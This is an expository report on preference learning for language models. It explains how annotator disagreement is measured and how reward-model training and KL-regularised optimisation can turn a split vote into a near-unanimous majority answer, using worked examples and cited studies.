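# Contested comparisons in preference learning: margins, majority bias and social distortion

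## How models learn from comparisons, and where disagreement enters

Preference learning is the part of a language model's training in which people's choices between answers set the standard for a good answer. After its initial training on internet text, a model can continue a passage, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful, polite or brief. Nobody has managed to write those qualities down as a formula, but people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of answer people pick.

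The best-known version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) describes its current use alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference learning handles much of what no program can check, such as tone and style. People disagree about these things, so training one model on everybody's choices has to handle the disagreement in some way.

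### What annotators supply

Preference learning starts from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, describes a typical routine. An annotator writes a prompt, reads responses from two variants of the model, and must choose one, then rates the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues instead had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, all from one person.

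Those contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most of this disagreement is missing from the training data because, to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons. For those comparisons, the data show which response one contractor preferred, but not whether another might have chosen differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2024), a paper on reward models and diverse preferences, describes one annotator and one binary judgment per pair as the convention.

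Disagreement becomes visible when several annotators judge the same pair of responses. The *vote share*, p, is the fraction of a population of annotators that prefers the first response. A *contested pair* is one on which annotators are substantially split, so p is well away from both 0 and 1. A handful of votes, such as six out of ten for the first response, gives only a rough estimate of p.

Two invented pairs will serve as test cases throughout, each with ten annotators who stand in for the whole population.

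In the **length pair**, the prompt is "Is a gold or a silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response is a short paragraph, and the second is a list of considerations several times as long. Six annotators prefer the short response and four prefer the long one, so p = 0.6.

In the arithmetic pair, the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" The first response is 102, which is correct, and the second is 112. Nine of ten annotators choose the first, so p = 0.9. The tenth misread or clicked the wrong button.

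Both have counterparts in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs on which annotators disagreed in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The necklace prompt comes from MultiPref, and its two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Length was the most common cause of disagreement, present in 38% of the disputed pairs examined from one dataset and 44% from the other. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

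A developer with ten votes on a pair must turn them into training examples. One option is to give the pair a single *majority label*, the response most annotators chose, and discard the dissenting votes. Under this rule, the length pair and the arithmetic pair enter training in the same form, as a win for the first response. The other option is to use *pooled labels*, which keep each annotator's label as a separate training example. The length pair then contributes six wins for the short answer and four for the long one. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the standard choice when several annotators have labelled a pair.

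### From choices to scores

In classic RLHF, developers first train a *reward model*, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer. Annotators choose between responses rather than score them, so developers need a way to relate those choices to the numbers.

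That connection is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the first and second response. The *reward gap*, d, is the learned score of the first response minus that of the second, d = r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring the first response is the logistic function of this gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability near 1. Because only the gap matters, adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

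Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison this means minimising the *logistic loss*, where d now runs from the chosen response to the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(d)

The loss is high when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's lead grows. Each comparison pushes the score gap d wider with strength 1 − σ(d), which is one half when the scores are tied and very small when the chosen response scores much higher.

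Consider what this does to the length pair if nothing else constrains its scores. With pooled labels, six examples push the short answer up and four push it down. The pushes balance where 6 × (1 − σ(d)) = 4 × σ(d), which is to say where σ(d) = 0.6. In general the balance falls at

d = log(p / (1 − p))

which gives a gap of about 0.41 for the length pair and about 2.20 for the arithmetic pair. So the pooled scores retain the vote share, and anyone could read it back off the gap. With majority labels there is no opposing push and no balance point. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, for both pairs alike, and what stops the growth is the end of training or the pull of other examples on the same network. (Real reward models must fit hundreds of thousands of pairs with shared parameters, so even pooled labels reproduce p only roughly.)

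One modification of this loss will matter a good deal later. A *margin*, m, is an amount subtracted from the reward gap inside the training loss:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

The preferred response now needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. With m = 1, the loss pushes the scores apart as strongly at a lead of 1 as the ordinary loss does at a tie.

Developers can set m in different ways, and two of them are easy to confuse. A *strength margin* depends on how strongly an annotator says they prefer one response. *Llama 2* used one, large for "significantly better" and small for close calls. The ratings were somewhat informative. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice for 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or unsure, where chance would be 50%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports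 that Meta later dropped the term because the improvement diminished as the data grew. A *vote-split margin* depends on how much annotators agree with each other. It is near zero for an even split and largest for unanimity. *Beyond the Binary* proposed a margin of this kind. If all ten annotators of the length pair felt strongly about their choice, a strength margin would be large and a vote-split margin small.

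### From scores to a trained model

The second stage changes the language model itself. For a given prompt the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Call these probabilities π after training and π₀ before it. Reinforcement learning adjusts π so that the model's responses earn high scores on average, less a penalty for drifting away from π₀:

maximise: average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

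Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The *KL weight*, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, and because without it the language model can end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled so that the total is 1. For two responses this becomes

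π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^(d/λ)

A larger reward gap makes the odds favor the higher-reward option more strongly, and λ controls the size of this effect. When λ is small, even a modest gap shifts the odds substantially.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula above around. If a reward gap determines the best model, then a model also determines the reward gap for which it would be best:

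d = λ × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − λ × log(π(B) / π₀(B))

The awkward rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting this d into the logistic loss, with A as the chosen response, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( λ × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − λ × log(π(B) / π₀(B)) )

In DPO, the developer trains the language model directly on the pairs. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. This adjustment depends on the model's errors, not on how many annotators agreed. As Lambert notes, DPO gives every pair equal weight. DPO has a reward gap, so it can also use a margin, and the points above about majority and pooled labels apply to it too.

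The symbol β has different meanings in different papers. Rafailov and colleagues, like most of the DPO literature, use it for the KL weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use it for how reliably a person's comparisons follow that person's own utilities, meaning the benefit they actually get from each response. In their model, a person who gets utility u(A) from one response and u(B) from the other chooses the first with probability σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, put β⁻¹ in front of the KL penalty, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, the reverse of the DPO convention. In this report, λ is always the KL weight and β is always *choice sharpness*, the quantity in Gölz and colleagues' formula. Some papers call choice sharpness temperature and others call it inverse temperature.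 Here, a higher β means that people choose more consistently in line with their own utilities.

### What should one model do with each pair?

The arithmetic pair looks easy. The model should say 102 every time, not 112 to one user in ten, and the tenth annotator would presumably agree after a second look. Rafailov and colleagues give a similar case, in which a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold but should not assert it in half of its answers.

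Several policies are defensible for the length pair. The model could always give the short answer, since more people like it. It could give the short answer 60% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a similar goal, that a model's output should reflect the population shares of groups with different preferences. The model could learn which users want detail. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

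The standard pipeline uses the Bradley-Terry model, which treats both splits as noise around a single true ranking. That assumption fits the misclick but not the four people who want a longer answer. Drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators really do disagree, fitting a reward model also aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer meant to choose a way of doing so. The value of p alone is not enough to identify the kind of split, because a hard factual question could also divide annotators 6 to 4.

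Critics of the standard pipeline make two separate claims about how it handles such splits.

Training favours majorities beyond their share, a tendency called *majority bias*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an extreme case: if 51% of labelers prefer one response and the developer maximises reward with no penalty, the model produces that response every time. The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate, so better labels would not help.

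The second claim is that some other model would have given users higher average utility than the trained one. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by *social distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility across users to the average utility the trained model provides.

A model can do badly on one count and well on the other. Take the length pair and suppose β is so high that everyone votes for the answer that serves them better. Suppose first that the stakes are equal: each of the six gets utility 0.8 from the short answer and 0.6 from the long one, and for the other four the numbers are reversed. Now suppose instead that the six barely care (0.8 against 0.7), while the four badly need the detail (0.1 from the short answer, 0.9 from the long one). The vote is 6 to 4 both times, but the average utilities differ:

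| | Always short | Short 60% of the time | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The four care much more | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With equal stakes, the model that always gives the short answer has the maximum possible majority bias, but it also gives the highest average utility of the three. Matching the vote share would make users slightly worse off. When the four care much more, the same model gives an average utility of 0.52, compared with the 0.78 that was available, a ratio of 1.5. Matching the vote share then recovers less than half of the loss.

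## How controversy among annotators is measured and tested

A six-to-four vote can come from ten annotators who were more or less guessing, or from two groups with clear but different preferences. Most preference datasets don't contain enough information to distinguish these cases, but researchers have worked out which extra questions would provide it.

Datasets with several labels per pair at least show how often annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two such datasets, whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They picked a response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into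 preferences by subtracting one from the other, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By that rule annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% and 15% of all pairs the split was sharper, with significant preferences in both directions. (HelpSteer2 originally came out without its most disputed pairs, which its creators had removed during data cleaning.)

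To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted them into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
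| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

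The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes. With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by several points. The two datasets differ a lot on refusals, so the mix of causes probably depends on which prompts the developers collected.

The last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as hallucinations and garbled output. The researchers classified pairs by reading them, so they couldn't detect misclicks like that of the tenth annotator of the arithmetic pair. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disputes, but the row doesn't measure that kind of error. The taxonomy supports the claim that most disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, though it doesn't establish how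 many of the recorded disagreements arose for that reason.

### Putting a number on a split

The simplest measure of controversy is the vote share p. The closer p is to one half, the more contested the pair. An equivalent measure is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree, 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 for the length pair and 0.18 for the arithmetic pair.

Entropy is another common choice. For a vote between two responses it is

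H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which runs from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for an even split. The length pair scores 0.97 and the arithmetic pair 0.47. With only two options, entropy ranks pairs in exactly the same order as the disagreement rate, so it adds nothing. It becomes more useful when annotators can also declare a tie or grade their preference, but it ignores the order of the grades. Five annotators who strongly prefer the first response and five who slightly prefer it produce 1 bit of entropy. So do five who strongly prefer the first and five who strongly prefer the second.

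Papers that introduce a dataset usually report chance-corrected agreement instead. The reasoning is that two people who choose at random will still agree about half the time, and this should earn no credit. Cohen's kappa is the best-known version:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Because the correction for chance depends on how often annotators choose each label, κ can differ even when annotators are equally reliable. In a dataset made up entirely of pairs like the arithmetic one, two annotators who independently pick the better answer 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, each annotator picks "first" half of the time, so chance agreement is 50% and κ = 0.64. If the better answer always comes first,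 each annotator picks "first" 90% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 82% and κ falls to 0.

Kappa also describes a whole dataset, so it cannot show which pairs are contested. With responses in random order, a dataset of length pairs has κ = 0.04, and an even mix of length and arithmetic pairs has κ = 0.34. A dataset in which every pair has a vote share of about 0.79 also has κ = 0.34, although none of its pairs is as contested as the length pair.

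Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both closer to chance than to full agreement. The weights are quadratic, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-step scale, a disagreement between significant preferences in opposite directions is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a one-step disagreement.

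Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing labels and varying numbers of annotators, which suits a dataset like HelpSteer2. Like kappa, however, it depends on what counts as chance agreement. For the arithmetic-style dataset, alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64 when the responses are in random order, and 0 when the better answer always comes first.

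Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, collect further objections to this family of measures, among them that minority opinions barely register and that values from different experiments are hard to compare. They prefer a measure of polarization, normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), which looks for a second peak in the ratings. Take the frequency of each rating on an ordered scale and find the most common one, the main peak. Moving away from that peak in either direction, the frequencies should fall. nDFU is the largest single-step rise along the way, divided by the height of the main peak:

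nDFU = max(fᵢ − f of the neighbour nearer the peak) / f of the peak

If there is no rise, nDFU is 0. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the annotators choose one end of the scale and half choose the other.

Suppose the ten annotators of the length pair answer on a four-step scale: strongly short, slightly short, slightly long, strongly long. If the counts are 1, 5, 3 and 1, the frequencies fall on both sides of the peak, and nDFU is 0. If the counts are 5, 1, 1 and 3, the frequency rises by 0.2 at the last step, and dividing that by the peak of 0.5 gives an nDFU of 0.4. The vote is 6 to 4 for short in both cases, so nDFU shows a difference here that the vote share does not.

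nDFU needs graded ratings. A vote between two responses gives a histogram with only two bars, and the second is never taller than the peak, so nDFU is 0 for every pair, even one split 50:50. nDFU is also unreliable with few annotators. If three people answer 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, the gaps at 2 and 4 raise nDFU to 1, as if the annotators had split into two opposing camps.

### How far a few votes can mislead

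MultiPref uses four annotators per pair, which is more than is usual in the field but still a very small sample. If 90% of the population prefers the same response, all four annotators agree with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.656, so about 34% of such pairs show at least one dissenting vote. If the population is split 50:50, all four agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so 12.5% of these pairs look unanimous.

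Results are little better for the length pair, which has a true share of 0.6. Four random annotators tie 35% of the time and favor the long answer by a majority 18% of the time. They are unanimous 16% of the time.

These errors affect which pairs appear disputed. Suppose 90% of the population prefers the same response in four out of five pairs, and the population is evenly split on the rest. With four annotators per pair, 45% of all pairs would show some dissent, and about three in five of those would be pairs on which 90% of the population agrees. Any training method that treats pairs differently based on how their annotators split will therefore often apply that treatment to the wrong pairs.

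Having more annotators also makes a dataset look more controversial. If 90% of all annotators would prefer the same response, the chance of at least one dissent is 27% with three annotators, 34% with four and 41% with five. The 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2 therefore do not show that MultiPref's prompts are more divisive, especially since MultiPref asked annotators to compare responses and HelpSteer2 asked them to score each one separately.

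Collecting more votes reduces the sampling error in an observed vote share only slowly. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for an evenly split pair is 0.25 with four votes, 0.16 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. If six votes out of ten came from a random sample of a larger population, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 0.31 to 0.83. The length pair has no sampling error only because its ten annotators are treated as the whole population.

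### Noise, indifference or opposition

Even an exact vote share does not show why annotators are split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, characterise this ambiguity precisely. In their model, an annotator comparing two responses may favour the first, favour the second, or have no preference. Each annotator has stable tendencies but can waver between answers. Most interfaces require a choice, and the model assumes that annotators without a preference pick either response with equal probability.

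Under these assumptions, a 50:50 vote can come from two fixed camps of equal size, from a population in which everyone wavers, or from one in which nobody has a preference. A 6 to 4 vote is almost as ambiguous. Up to 80% of the annotators of the length pair could have no preference. Their random choices would give each answer four votes, and the remaining 20% would all favour the short answer. Collecting more anonymous votes cannot distinguish these populations, because they all produce the same split.

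Asking the same people again can settle part of it. Score a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and imagine each annotator's average score over many repetitions. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of these averages across annotators. It is large when people differ from one another in a lasting way and zero when everyone has the same tendencies. They then show that

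(rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

The proof uses the product of two votes, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The chance of a mismatch is therefore (1 − average product)/2. For two different people, the average product is μ², where μ is the average vote in the population. For one person asked twice, it is μ² + τ, because a lasting taste pushes both answers the same way. The mismatch rate is therefore τ/2 higher for two different people than for one person asked twice.

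Repeats alone cannot tell a waverer from someone with no preference, since both may change their answer. For that, the interface has to offer a "no preference" button. Here are three populations that would all split 6 to 4 on the length pair:

| What lies behind the vote | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six always want short, four always want long | 48% | 0% | 0% |
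| Everyone picks short 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 80% don't care, 20% want short | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Both questions together identify the amount of persistent disagreement and the share of people without a preference. Neither is enough alone.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tendencies are fixed. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more settled than they are, so the repeated questions need to be spaced apart. The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct sorting into noise, lasting disagreement and missing preference. With the settings of their own simulation, the worst-case bounds for one pair at 95% confidence are about 36,000 ordinary votes and 9,000 repeated questions. In the simulation itself, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64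 of each extra kind were enough to sort the cases reliably, but that is still far more than anyone collects for a single pair. All of their data were synthetic. A developer could more realistically repeat questions on a small calibration set and estimate τ for a type of pair, such as pairs that differ mainly in length.

Rating each response separately also avoids the forced choice. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On average they accepted about two of the three responses, which asking only for the best response would have hidden. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that several answers were valid under different cultural or practical frames, and the participants'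 written reasons support that in some cases. The 79% figure itself is weak evidence for it, because random ratings with the same overall acceptance rate of 65% would put about 80% of prompts in that group.

Most preference datasets have neither repeats nor separate ratings. But they often have many different pairs, and the answers can reveal opposed camps if the developer knows which ones came from the same person. One answer per person is not enough, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove with a short example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Let each person's utility be a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length and formality, and let choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Half of the population has one set of weights, and the other half has the same weights with every sign reversed. If the first half chooses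 response A with probability σ(x), the second chooses it with probability σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the average is exactly one half for every pair. One answer per person therefore can't distinguish these camps from a population with no preferences, or from two equal camps opposed about something else.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach the same negative result by another route and show that a second comparison from each person is enough. Suppose half of a population always prefers short answers and the other half always prefers long ones. If each person chooses between a short and a long answer on two separate prompts, half will pick short both times and half will pick long both times. In a population with no preference, 25% of people would fall into each of the four possible combinations. Both populations split 50:50 on each prompt, so only the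 link between each person's two choices distinguishes them.

The general theorem shows that two linked comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of tastes, given enough people. It assumes that utilities are linear in the features and that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space. It also fixes the overall strength of everyone's tastes at the same level, so it cannot identify whether some people care more than others about everything.

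Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per person is also enough to distinguish a population of opposed camps from an indifferent one. In a graded comparison, the annotator reports whether their preference exceeds a set strength. Many people report a strong preference when the population is divided, and nobody does when it is indifferent. Several datasets already collect such ratings, but the theorem assumes that everyone means the same thing by "strong" and that the developer can control how far apart the two responses are.

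Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to have each person choose once among three responses. Suppose the responses are a short, a medium and a long answer, and each camp usually but not always chooses its favourite. The choices might then split 44%, 12% and 44%, whereas an indifferent population would choose each answer a third of the time. The proof, which they take from earlier work in econometrics, again requires linear utilities and enough variety in the responses. It also requires that people's tastes do not affect which responses they see.

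In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exactly opposed, each user made a single choice. Models trained on choices among three options predicted the preferences of each opposed type with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on choices between two. Accuracy for the third type was 63% with three options and 65% with two. Models trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77% for the opposed types, so a single choice among three options recovered only a small part of what could be learned.

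Chidambaram and colleagues write that pairwise choices fail for any finite number of choices per user, but their proof covers only one choice per user. Their broader claim appears to conflict with a theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that two choices per user can be enough under the conditions above. Ge and colleagues also extend the theorem to noisy Bradley-Terry choices. Both results favour keeping annotator identifiers, which many datasets omit. Halpern and colleagues add that the time an annotator takes to decide, which is easier to collect, can carry information about how strong the preference is.

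### Tracing a split to groups

If a split lasts, a developer may want to know who is on each side, and can test a guess using random partitions. For example, the six annotators who want the short necklace answer might all use phones, while the four who want the long one all use laptops. Of the 45 pairs of annotators, 24 disagree, but no pair within a device group does. To see whether this could be luck, the developer can shuffle the device labels many times, keeping the group sizes at six and four. A perfect separation comes up on average once in 210 shuffles, so device looks like a good explanation.

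The fit is less convincing if the developer tried twenty attributes before finding this one, because the probability that at least one of them fits perfectly by chance is then about 9%. The method can't show whether disagreement on the arithmetic pair follows group lines, because the single dissenter belongs to some group whatever the attribute.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos extend the idea to whole datasets with a metric they call apunim. For each item they compute nDFU within a group, such as women, and average it over all items. They do the same for random groups of equal size, and then calculate

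apunim = (average nDFU in the group − average nDFU in random groups) / (1 − average nDFU in random groups)

They average over items because pooling the ratings first can hide a real divide between groups. If men rate one comment as toxic and women rate another as toxic, each group's pooled ratings have two peaks, and gender no longer appears to explain the disagreement. A preference dataset could produce the same effect if one group wanted short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones.

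The paper's interpretation of the metric's sign is the reverse of what the formula implies. It describes positive values as disagreement between the group and everyone else, and negative values as disagreement inside the group. In one of its simulated examples, however, the ratings of a misogynistic comment have an nDFU of 0.62 overall, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explains much of the polarization. If random groups averaged 0.50, the formula would give −0.80 for women and −0.26 for men. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the size of a reported value is easier to interpret than its sign.

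Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the metric to four datasets of toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety ratings, none of which contains preference pairs. Two of them, Kumar and Sap, typically have five or six annotators per item. The others, DICES-350 and DICES-990, have 123 and about 73 per item. Gender and ethnicity were the most consistent factors. In the Sap data, for instance, men scored 0.09 and women −0.24. Transgender annotators in the Kumar data had the largest value, 0.53, but it came from a tiny sample.

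Their significance test deserves some scepticism. As they describe it, a t-test compares the observed value with the average from the random partitions. That average becomes more precise with every extra partition, so almost any difference will count as significant with enough partitions. They list even a value of −0.0017 as significant. Counting how many random partitions produce a value as extreme as the observed one, as in the necklace example, would avoid the problem. The researchers tried a test of this kind but abandoned it because it required too much computation.

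They also asked how many annotators such an analysis needs. The estimates became steadier as they added annotators, but improved little beyond about 20 per item. Only the two DICES datasets have that many annotators, and most of their items are hardly polarized, so 20 is only a reasonable planning figure for such work. Even with 20 annotators, a single vote share has a standard error of 0.11.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos claim that some polarization cannot be attributed to any group of annotators. For each Kumar and Sap item, they searched every possible group of three or more annotators for the one with the lowest nDFU. The DICES items have too many annotators for an exhaustive search, so they drew 1,000 random partitions of each item's annotators. Every DICES item had a group with an nDFU of zero, but for many Kumar and Sap items the lowest value was above zero. They suggest that the few people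 who rated those items did not include the group that would explain the split.

A simpler explanation follows from the definition. Three annotators who gave the same rating form a group with an nDFU of exactly zero. On a five-point scale, any eleven annotators must include three who agree in this way, so unexplained polarization cannot occur on an item with eleven or more annotators. With five annotators, it can arise merely because their answers are scattered. The finding is therefore little evidence that some disagreements have no social explanation, though it is a good reason to distrust polarization scores based on five people.

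### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these tests assume that annotators have preferences, or at least know when they have none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption is often false. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Respondents with no opinion often make one up to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording the question changes their answer.

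Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a one-line greeting in reply, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they compared prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

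They then sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical content, and attributed 57% to people having no preference and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These are shares of cases selected for being inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all labels reflect no preference. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment about whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

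One objection is that ratings vary more than choices do. Someone who scores two answers 60 and 40 one day and 80 and 55 the next has changed both ratings but preferred the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. Their concern is mainly with judgments about values, such as harm and political neutrality. Repeating pairwise comparisons would test how far this concern applies to ordinary preference data, but they note that the widely used datasets rarely include more than one judgment of the same output by the same person.

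They also report that the inconsistency leans in one direction. They use this to answer the objections that it is noise, which might average out over many annotators, or that a richer statistical model could absorb it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This effect is substantial, but its cause is unclear. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strict raters and remove more lenient views along with the noise.

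Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and subject. They concede most to the objection about cost. They propose repeating a small subset of items instead of testing everything, but leave open how small the subset can be.

Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation in how people judge. They think developers should reduce the errors but preserve the variation, which they consider valuable in itself, even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to recruit annotators who reflect the intended users, publish each annotator's labels, and collect ratings alongside comparisons. They admit that telling error from variation is still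 hard in practice.

Consistency checks cannot fully separate real disagreement from different readings of the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean reassuring. Each will give the same answer every time, so a repeat test will record a lasting disagreement, even though they might agree completely if the instructions said which kind of help was meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to catch such cases. They describe whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency improves the reward model as an open question.

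## How standard training turns a split vote into a majority verdict

Six of ten annotators prefer the short answer in the length pair, but a model trained on their votes may give it almost every time. Turning the votes into labels can cause this on its own, and so can optimizing the language model later.

### From a 6 to 4 vote to a 98% answer

Pooled labels give the length pair a reward gap of 0.405, which preserves the 60% vote share. With a majority label, a larger gap always lowers the loss, from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. At a gap of 5, the model predicts that 99.3% of people prefer the short answer.

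Datasets with one annotator per pair fall in between. No single pair has opposing labels, but labels can still conflict across pairs. If 40% of annotators choose the longer answer on many similar prompts, a network that treats those prompts as similar will learn a moderate gap.

The next step is to train the language model on these scores. With the pooled-label gap, the formula for the best model's odds becomes

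π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

The vote odds for the length pair are 1.5 to 1 in favor of the short answer. If the model starts with even odds, training with λ = 1 matches the vote odds, and the model gives the short answer 60% of the time. Training with λ = 0.1 raises the vote odds to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, and the model gives the short answer 98.3% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and put the usual range of λ at 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, at λ = 0.1, the model gives the answer an 80% majority prefers 99.9999% of the time.

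The table shows how often the model gives the short answer under different assumptions. In the last column, training on majority labels happened to stop at a gap of 3.

| λ | Pooled labels, even start | Pooled labels, start favours long 10 to 1 | Majority label, even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

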